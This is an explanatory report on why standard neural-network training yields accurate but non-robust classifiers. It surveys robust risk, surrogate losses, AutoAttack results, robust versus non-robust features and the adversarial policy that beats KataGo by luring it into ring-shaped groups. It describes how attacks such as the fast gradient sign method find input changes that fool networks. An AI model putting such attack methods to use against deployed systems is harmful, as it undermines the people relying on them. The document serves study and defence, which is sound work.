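# Why standard neural-network training optimises accuracy rather than robustness, and what non-convex optimisation leaves unguaranteed

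## What does standard training optimise, and what would robustness require?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. People usually judge a neural-network classifier by its accuracy, the share of new inputs that it labels correctly. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label when someone alters the input slightly. A network can be very accurate but barely robust, because changes too small for a person to notice can turn its correct answers into wrong ones. Part of the explanation is the quantity that training minimises, and another part is how little has been proved about the procedure that minimises it.

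### The network and its risk

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, the weights, and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning* that engineers typically choose this generic design without reference to any model of how the data arise. Whatever is specific to the task therefore has to be in the weights.

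Choosing the weights takes data. Theory assumes that pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label, come independently from one fixed but unknown source, a probability distribution D. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats this as an idealisation, useful because it separates the sample in hand from the population on which the network should do well. A loss function then assigns a number to how bad the output f(x) is when the right label is y. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh pair from D:

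R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this, since nobody knows D. The empirical risk puts an average over the n training examples in its place:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Standard training adjusts the weights to lower the empirical risk. Engineers hold back separate examples, the test data, to estimate how well the trained network performs on the population. The network's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs it labels correctly.

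### From counting errors to cross-entropy

If accuracy is the aim, the obvious loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average of this zero-one loss is the error rate. Training cannot lower it directly, because training relies on gradients, the derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Nudge a weight a little and almost always no label changes, so the error count stays flat; at the rare point where a label flips, the count jumps. The derivative is zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, notes, which leaves a gradient method nothing to follow. Other methods fare little better in general. Bartlett and colleagues recall that minimising the error count is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. (The exception is when some linear classifier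 gets every training example right. Linear programming then finds one efficiently.)

Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the error count. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy. Softmax first turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. As *Bound to Disagree* (2026) defines them, the zero-one loss depends only on which score is largest, while cross-entropy also depends on the gaps between scores and grows without limit as the probability of the correct label goes to zero.

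For example, a one-layer classifier takes two numbers as input and chooses among three labels, with weights (0, 1) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0, 0) for ship. The correct label for the input (1, 2) is dog. Multiplying the input by the weights gives scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, so the classifier wrongly answers cat. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. The probability of dog is therefore 2.72/11.11 = 0.245, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.245 = 1.41.

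A gradient step moves each weight against its derivative:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The step is stochastic when the gradient comes from one random example, or from a small batch, rather than from the whole training set. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, write out the batch version, whose average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full one. For the one-layer classifier, the gradient for each label's weights is the input times (probability − target), where the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With η = 0.1, the weights for dog move from (1, 0) to (1, 0) + 0.1 · 0.755 · (1, 2) = (1.076, 0.151). The weights for cat move from (0, 1) to (−0.067, 0.867). Repeating the step on the same example gives:

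| | Cat score | Dog score | Ship score | Cross-entropy | Answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | cat | 1 |
| After one step | 1.67 | 1.38 | −0.05 | 0.95 | cat | 1 |
| After two steps | 1.41 | 1.68 | −0.09 | 0.66 | dog | 0 |

The first step cuts the cross-entropy by a third but doesn't change the number of errors. That reduction is still progress, and the second step builds on it to produce a correct answer.

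Training optimises accuracy in the sense that lowering the average cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on the error rate. When the network's answer is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. If the average is 0.01, the error rate is at most 1.4%. Frank gives the two-class form of this bound for data that some classifier can label perfectly.

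A stronger link is called consistency. A surrogate is consistent if any sequence of functions that drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. With two classes, cross-entropy is the function ln(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the score, signed so that it is positive when the answer is right. Frank quotes the test for convex losses of this kind (convexity comes up below), which is that the loss must be differentiable at zero and slope downwards there. Cross-entropy has slope −1/2 at zero, so it passes. But this result assumes unlimited data and a choice among all functions, whereas a real network is trained on limited data and can represent only some functions. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds that minimising a surrogate often yields the classifier with the lowest possible error, but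 that this depends heavily on the set of functions from which training can choose. So "training optimises accuracy" is shorthand for saying that training lowers a smooth quantity whose minimum, under good conditions, is also the point of best accuracy on D.

### Adding the worst case

Robustness needs a different expectation. Let δ be a change to the input and Δ the set of changes that count as small. The robust risk is

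R_rob(f) = E[max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) treats minimising the expected worst-case loss as a separate learning problem from minimising the ordinary expected loss. The formulas differ only in the maximum, which makes each example contribute the highest loss at any point near it.

Researchers usually define which inputs count as near by choosing a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Image files store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which engineers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

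The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite orders. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255, the full ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 length of only 1, but an ℓ∞ length about 32 times the budget. Zhao notes that neither norm perfectly models human perception. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and smooth distortions as alternatives, and say the right choice of Δ depends on the domain.

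Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly under every change within the budget. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because δ = 0 is always an allowed change. An adversarial example is an input with an allowed change that makes the network's answer wrong. Wang and colleagues found three definitions in use: the answer changes, it differs from the original label, or it differs from the true label of the altered input. The robust risk uses the original label, because nobody has labels for the altered inputs. This makes sense only if the budget is too small to change the true label, for example by turning a cat into a dog.

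The maximum is difficult to compute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a network's loss is generally not concave in δ, so gradient ascent may miss the worst change. An attack is a search of this kind, so it can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, and establishing a lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Adversarial training, the usual way to reduce the robust risk, runs such a search within each training step.

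The surrogate is also harder to justify for robustness. Frank reports that no convex loss is consistent for the robust error rate on every data distribution. In Frank's example, two labels are equally likely, and the inputs for both are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε. Let the score be 1/n everywhere except at the exact centre, where it is −1/n. As n grows, the scores approach zero, which gives the lowest possible convex loss on this data. But the centre lies within ε of every input, so a change of at most ε can turn any positive answer negative, and the robust error rate is 100%. Giving every input the same label would reduce it to 50%. Frank considers such distributions atypical, and convex surrogates do work when the data have a density and the best robust classifier is essentially unique.

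### Random noise and new data sources

Engineers also use "robustness" for properties that involve no worst case, such as stability under random noise. This definition replaces the maximum over δ with an average over changes drawn from some noise distribution. If a network gives wrong answers in a thousandth of the space around an input, that counts as a thousandth of an error on average, but as a whole error under the worst-case definition.

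A network can classify clean images accurately and tolerate small random noise, yet fail when changes are chosen to mislead it. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, in the standard way on CIFAR-10 and reached 94.85% clean accuracy. They added uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per value, close to 8/255, to the images the network had labelled correctly. On average, it still labelled 97.64% of the noisy copies correctly, but this fell to 47.07% with noise of up to 0.12. Accuracy on the test set was 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that search for the worst change to each image.

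The right measure depends on where the changes come from. Wang and colleagues argue for using the average when there is no opponent. In their example, a network that reads medical scans might withstand every small change on 80% of scans but fail often under ordinary sensor noise on the rest. A network that withstands 95% of random changes overall could be safer for patients, even if it withstands every small change on far fewer scans. Their argument seems right for sensor noise, but a high average does not help against someone who is looking for the failures.

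A changed data source is a different case again, because the distribution D itself changes. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on clear, sunny images that struggles in rain. No budget limits how much a rainy street differs from a sunny one, pixel by pixel, so a network could satisfy any small-change requirement around its sunny examples and still fail in rain. From here on, robustness means worst-case robustness unless stated otherwise.

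### What the average leaves out

The ordinary risk constrains a network only where data fall. The network's answer at x + δ doesn't affect the population risk if D never produces that point, and it doesn't affect the empirical risk unless the point is in the training set. Two networks that agree on all the data therefore have the same risk, even if one of them is wrong at points very close to every example. Zhao notes that the robust risk covers a continuum of nearby points, many of which may not be natural data.

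The classifier in the table is an example of this. After two steps it correctly classifies (1, 2) as dog, with a cross-entropy of 0.66. If each input number can change by up to 0.2, the worst point is (0.8, 2.2), which it classifies as cat, with a cross-entropy of 0.82. The robust risk would include that error and the higher loss, but standard training uses the loss at the original point, so its next gradient contains no term for (0.8, 2.2).

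Under a budget of 8/255, each colour value in an image can take up to 17 levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, and the empirical risk on unmodified examples includes only one of them.

The average loss does not limit how steep a network's function may be. With fixed weights, the function is continuous and its output cannot change arbitrarily fast, but it can still be steep enough to cross from dog to cat within any given perturbation budget. A noisy data source would produce some of the nearby points by itself, but they would count only in proportion to their probability, so a rare bad direction would add almost nothing to the average. The standard objective therefore allows a fragile network, though this does not prove that training must produce one. Experiments have found that networks trained this way are sensitive to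 small changes, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives this finding as its reason for introducing the robust objective.

### Why the end point is uncertain

Standard training does aim for a low empirical risk, but whether gradient steps reach the lowest value depends on the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The function w² is convex, and small enough gradient steps from any start lead to its global minimum, the lowest value it takes anywhere. The function 3w⁴ − 4w³ − 12w² + 32 is not convex. It has one valley at w = −1, where its value is 27, and a deeper one at w = 2, where its value is 0. From any negative start, small steps downhill end at −1, where the slope is zero even though a lower point exists. Zhao notes that the tangent to a convex function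 never rises above its graph, so a zero slope guarantees a global minimum.

Cross-entropy is convex in the weights of the one-layer classifier above. Adding layers makes it non-convex because weights in different layers multiply each other. With two weights in a chain and the squared loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give a loss of 0, while the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives 1. The slope at (0, 0) is zero, so a stationary point need not be a minimum. The two zero-loss settings compute the same function, but in a large network, settings with equally low loss can compute functions that differ away from the training data.

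Two questions remain. Why does an objective built for accuracy permit fragile networks, and what in the data lets fragility improve accuracy? What is known about where gradient descent stops on a non-convex loss and which of many equally accurate networks it finds?

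## How far apart are accuracy and robustness in networks trained the usual way?

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* how tiny changes to an image can make an accurate network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy followed in 2014 with *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples*, which introduced the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to compute such changes, and suggested that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, credit both papers with showing that a small change can alter a network's classification while people see the same image.

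### Accuracy under AutoAttack

Most current measurements use AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust networks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two of the attacks climb the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, moving back inside the budget after each step. One of these pushes the image away from its correct label, and the other pushes it towards particular wrong labels. A third attack looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. The fourth tries random changes to square patches, without using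 gradients, and keeps those that help. Using different attacks matters because some networks have gradients that don't guide a search to adversarial examples even when they exist nearby, so a single weak attack would make these networks look robust.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, 2026) found that face-recognition networks do about as badly under AutoAttack as the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained. They tested ResNet-18 and the much deeper ResNet-152 on two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA. Some networks had ordinary training, while others had defences meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing the training photographs. The paper's text gives 0% robust accuracy at about 8/255 for every defence, but its detailed results include two exceptions, 0.4% and 0.3%, both for CelebA networks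 with the same defence.

Since a column of zeros hides any differences between networks, Torp and colleagues repeated the attacks with smaller budgets. The networks without defences scored as follows:

| Photographs | Network | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 89.6% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
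| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 85.9% | 74.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

A change of 0.0025 is enough to remove most of the accuracy. That is about two-thirds of one level on the 0-to-255 scale, which is finer than an ordinary image file can store.

Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to which network is more fragile. Two ResNet-152 networks with different privacy defences had clean accuracies of 92.8% and 91.1% on FaceScrub. At ε = 0.0005, the first scored 84.7% and the second 0.0%. Torp and colleagues attribute such differences to how far each network relies on signals that are predictive but fragile. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) has a milder example from a 100-class version of ImageNet. With a budget of 0.25 (probably an ℓ2 length, since other budgets in the same experiments go up to 3), a DenseNet-161's accuracy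 fell from 83.3% on clean images to 57.5%, and a VGG-16's fell from 82.5% to 41.4%.

The gap also appears when attacks are limited by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values, instead of the ℓ∞ norm. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) set this limit to 4 on CIFAR-10, an average of about a third of a level per value. One gradient attack still changed a standard ResNet-18's answer on 96.0% of the images the network had classified correctly. Such attacks tend to make large changes to a few pixels, so the researchers also capped the change to any single value at 16/255. The attack then spread its changes more widely and still succeeded on 92.7%. On ImageNet, with an ℓ1 limit of 20, the best of three attacks succeeded on 76.0% of images against a different type of network, a vision transformer.

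Networks can avoid these low scores at the usual perturbation budgets. Reznik and colleagues examined four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which kept between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### Random changes and chosen changes

Zhang and colleagues' network withstood most random noise of roughly the same size as the changes that reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. A linear classifier shows how both can happen. Suppose it computes a single score,

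s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and chooses one label if s is positive and another if it is negative. A change δ moves the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If each δᵢ can be at most ε in size, the most damaging choice gives every δᵢ the full size ε and the sign that pushes the score the wrong way. The score then moves by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. If every weight is +1 or −1 and each value can change by at most ε = 8/255, the worst change moves the score by 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.

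If a coin flip decides the sign of each δᵢ instead, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has mean zero and variance nε², so the typical movement, its standard deviation, is ε√n ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.7. The worst change is therefore √n, or about 55, times as effective as a typical random one. This difference comes entirely from the pattern of signs, since both change every value by exactly 8/255 and have the same ℓ2 length.

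If the score on some image is 20, a change with random signs would have to move the score by more than 11 standard deviations to change the answer, which practically never happens. A deliberately chosen change can do so with a budget of only about 1.7/255. A tester who tried a million random changes would conclude that the classifier was stable around this image.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the ratio of how far the worst change moves the score to how far the random change does is largest when the weights are equal. If only one weight is nonzero, both changes move the score equally far. For an ℓ2 budget, the ratio is about √n whatever the weights are, because a random direction in n dimensions typically has only 1/√n of its length along any given line.

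Over a short enough distance, a deep network's score changes almost linearly, with the gradient taking the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method relies on this. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves each input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The distance over which the linear approximation holds depends on the network, so √n is only a rough guide to the gap in practice.

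Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how rarely random noise causes these failures. They divided CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a small image network on each. For every image that a gradient attack could turn into an error, they drew 2,000 random changes with 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the ℓ2 length of the attack. Even the largest changes usually didn't alter the network's answer, though they left the aeroplane barely recognisable to a person. Adding random noise during training reduced accuracy a lot and did little to stop the attacks.

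They also proved that the same combination arises in a simple model. The inputs of each class fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres of the two balls are 2c apart, and the classifier draws a flat boundary halfway between them. When the inputs are spread evenly through each ball, three bounds hold:

- The classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − ½(1 − c²)^(n/2).
- The share of inputs for which some change of length r or less produces a wrong answer is at least 1 − ½(1 − (r − c)²)^(n/2), for r between c and 1 + c.
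- The probability that a random change of length r or less produces a wrong answer is at most (1 − (c/(1 + r))²)^(n/2), for r greater than c.

With n = 3,072 and c = 0.1, the classifier is wrong on at most one input in 10 million. A chosen change of length 0.2 succeeds on all but one in 10 million, whereas a random change of up to that length succeeds at most about once in 44,000 tries. Random changes of up to length 1 succeed at most 2.1% of the time. This is because a random point in a high-dimensional ball typically lies within about 1/√n of the centre along any one direction, so nearly every input is about 0.1 from the boundary and a random change is almost entirely parallel to it.

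The model makes strong assumptions. The bounds weaken as inputs cluster, and become uninformative if the clustering is severe, as it may be for photographs. They also assume that r stays fixed as n grows, whereas the ℓ2 length of a fixed ℓ∞ budget grows with √n. Sutton and colleagues extend the results to curved boundaries and more general data. In the basic example, however, the fragility comes from the closeness of the classes rather than from training. Moving one ball by 0.2 places it exactly on top of the other, so no accurate classifier could be robust to changes of that length.

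### Rare errors close to most points

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task that has a robust solution. Each input lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions and is labelled by its sphere. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier that compared the input's distance from the centre with 1.15 would always be right, and would withstand any change shorter than 0.15.

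A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search then looked for errors near random points on the inner sphere, staying on that sphere so that the correct label could not change. It found them at an average distance of 0.18. That is very close, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

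A theorem in the same paper connects the error rate to this distance. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. The average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, some 6,000 times lower.

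The proof works by finding the arrangement that keeps the errors as far as possible from everything else, which is a round cap at one pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface extends to within about 0.10 of the equator, close to most points. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier except that it makes some errors, but it does assume that the data cover the sphere evenly. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on the task, and the measured distances came close to the theoretical limit for each error rate.

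The way out is to have no errors at all, and ordinary training does not reliably lead there. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. This network is perfect exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Given unlimited fresh data, training found such a solution. With a million training points, most of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. On a typical point, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. An attack picks a point where they don't.

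In another run, the researchers started this network from a perfect setting and trained it from there. The average loss fell, the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had appeared. This is direct evidence that lowering the average loss can make a robust network less robust.

Error rate seems to limit robustness less tightly on real images than on the spheres. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error found. Gilmer and colleagues then constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay at an average distance of 6.59. No trained network makes that set of errors, but it shows that the error rate alone cannot explain why the MNIST network is so fragile, although it can on the spheres.

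### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A game-playing program's average and worst-case results can differ as sharply as an image classifier's. KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself and now plays far better than people do. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search, whose effort is measured in visits per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. The opponent lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudges, and then captures the group. It could win even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, although it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

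Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add practice games that started from ring-shaped positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which the program and its opponent took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new program around a transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional design was at fault. They then trained new opponents against each defended program, and these opponents could query its network but not see its weights.

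| Repair | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped somewhat. The program with practice positions stopped losing to the original opponent, and attacks became harder to scale to programs that search more. The opponent that won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% when that program searched with 4,096 visits. But training that opponent used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Most of the successful strategies were new versions of the ring, although the 91% result came from a different trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

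KataGo's developers switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, after all these tests. The new networks are stronger, but given the 2024 transformer's losses, there is little reason to expect the change of design alone to remove the weakness.

These win rates differ from robust accuracy in that no budget keeps the opponent near ordinary play. It can make any legal move and can steer the game into positions that self-play rarely produces. The outcome also depends on a whole game, whereas robust accuracy concerns a single answer. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness partly by whether a program makes losing blunders that a person would avoid, and partly by how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that wins. With both measures, the failure of one attack doesn't show that untried attacks would also fail.

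### Language models on easy questions

Large language models also show a gap, though a smaller one, on simple questions that no adversary has altered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then used the results to calculate the probability that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 answers in all.

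The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, scored 93.4% and 73.7%.

Some of this drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, that would happen only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because its errors cluster on a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly in six tries, and half from questions it answered correctly only sometimes. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail other questions in the same family, so most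 failures do not look like a missing skill.

The strict score is still far from a worst-case measure. People wrote the variants in advance, and nobody searched for the wording or image most likely to make a particular model fail, so a model could pass all 16 tries and still fail on an image with a few carefully chosen pixel changes. The variants aren't limited in size under any norm, and some change the correct answer. Repeated runs can also produce failures, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, while an image classifier normally gives the same answer.

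The questions also don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The failure rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on easy questions in general. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the study did not test how consistently they handled repeats and variants.

### Whether larger models are more robust

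Larger models do better on some measures of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%. But the attacks were random noise, masks, altered objects, image corruptions and changes of style. None used a network's gradients to find the worst change within a small size limit, so we can infer little about ε-robustness from this trend.

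Training on broad data does not obviously protect a network against input changes chosen to cause errors. CLIP, a widely used model, learned from a huge number of captioned images. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the original CLIP has a robust accuracy of 0.0% on every dataset listed, including one on which its clean accuracy is 94.0%.

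The results of Kelly and colleagues partly answer this question for language models. Within each company's range, the more powerful models were generally more consistent. There were exceptions, such as Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 85.8% on the strict measure, compared with 80.5% for the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon. More reasoning before each answer also helped, raising Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all of that gain came on text and symbolic tasks, and the extra reasoning added only about 3 points on questions about what is in a picture.

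## Why would an accurate network rely on fragile signals?

Accurate networks may be fragile because some of the patterns that help them classify correctly are real but faint, so a small change to the input can reverse them. Standard training favours these patterns because they improve accuracy on unmodified inputs.

### One strong signal and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The remaining values are only faintly related to the label. Suppose there are 10,000, each normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

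A single weak value is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 values cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the direction opposite to y. It therefore gives the right label 99.87% of the time, more often than x₁ does.

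Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak value moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. A change of this size cannot flip the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone keeps its 95% accuracy.

The most accurate classifier for this task uses all the values and weights them by how strongly they favour one label over the other. On the log-odds scale, x₁ contributes ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, while the weak values together contribute 18 on average. The weak values therefore nearly always decide the answer:

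| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak values | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible combination | 99.95% | 0.6% |

More data or better training would not help here, because the best possible classifier is itself fragile.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this conflict on their task. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the budget is at least twice the mean of the weak values, then

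robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

When p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, one with 99% at most 19%, and one with 99.9% at most 1.9%.

The proof compares attacked inputs with rare unmodified ones. When an input labelled +1 with x₁ = +1 is attacked, x₁ stays at +1 but the weak values lean towards −1. An unmodified input labelled −1 looks exactly like this when its x₁ is wrong, so no classifier can tell the two apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Unmodified inputs with a wrong x₁ make up only 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on 1% of the data, so it can misclassify at most a fifth of these inputs. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that have a correct x₁. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, so its accuracy under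 attack is at most 19%, and it would be lower if some of the errors were on other inputs.

The theorem depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use x₁ alone, with perfect accuracy and complete robustness to any change smaller than 1. The theorem doesn't establish whether photographs contain signals that reliable. Even a reliable signal may not be enough, because standard training can produce a fragile classifier when a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

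Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real data, using linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. When the researchers trained on only the most strongly correlated pixels and then gradually added weaker ones, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Separating robust from fragile features

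Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image collections are full of signals like the weak values. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, which for labels of +1 and −1 means that

E[y · f(x)] > 0

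It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature, as they use the term, meets the first condition but not the second. In the artificial task, a weak value scores 0.03 on the first measure and −0.03 on the second, while x₁ scores 0.90 and 0.84. The standard loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

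Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. They began with the CIFAR-10 training images and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. To make a new "dog" image, they took a real dog image and a starting image chosen at random, regardless of its label. They adjusted the starting image's pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same values as the dog image in the network's last layer before the scores, then labelled the result "dog". Because the choice was random, whatever remained of the starting image should not help to predict the new label. In principle, the resulting "robust dataset" kept only the features that the robust network used.

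They built a "non-robust dataset" in the same way from a network with standard training. Finally, they trained new networks on both datasets in the standard way and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with ℓ2 budgets:

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
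| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a partly robust network, though one much less robust than the adversarially trained network. Since the training procedure did not optimise for robustness, the data must account for some of the fragility that standard training usually produces.

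### Learning from images that look mislabelled

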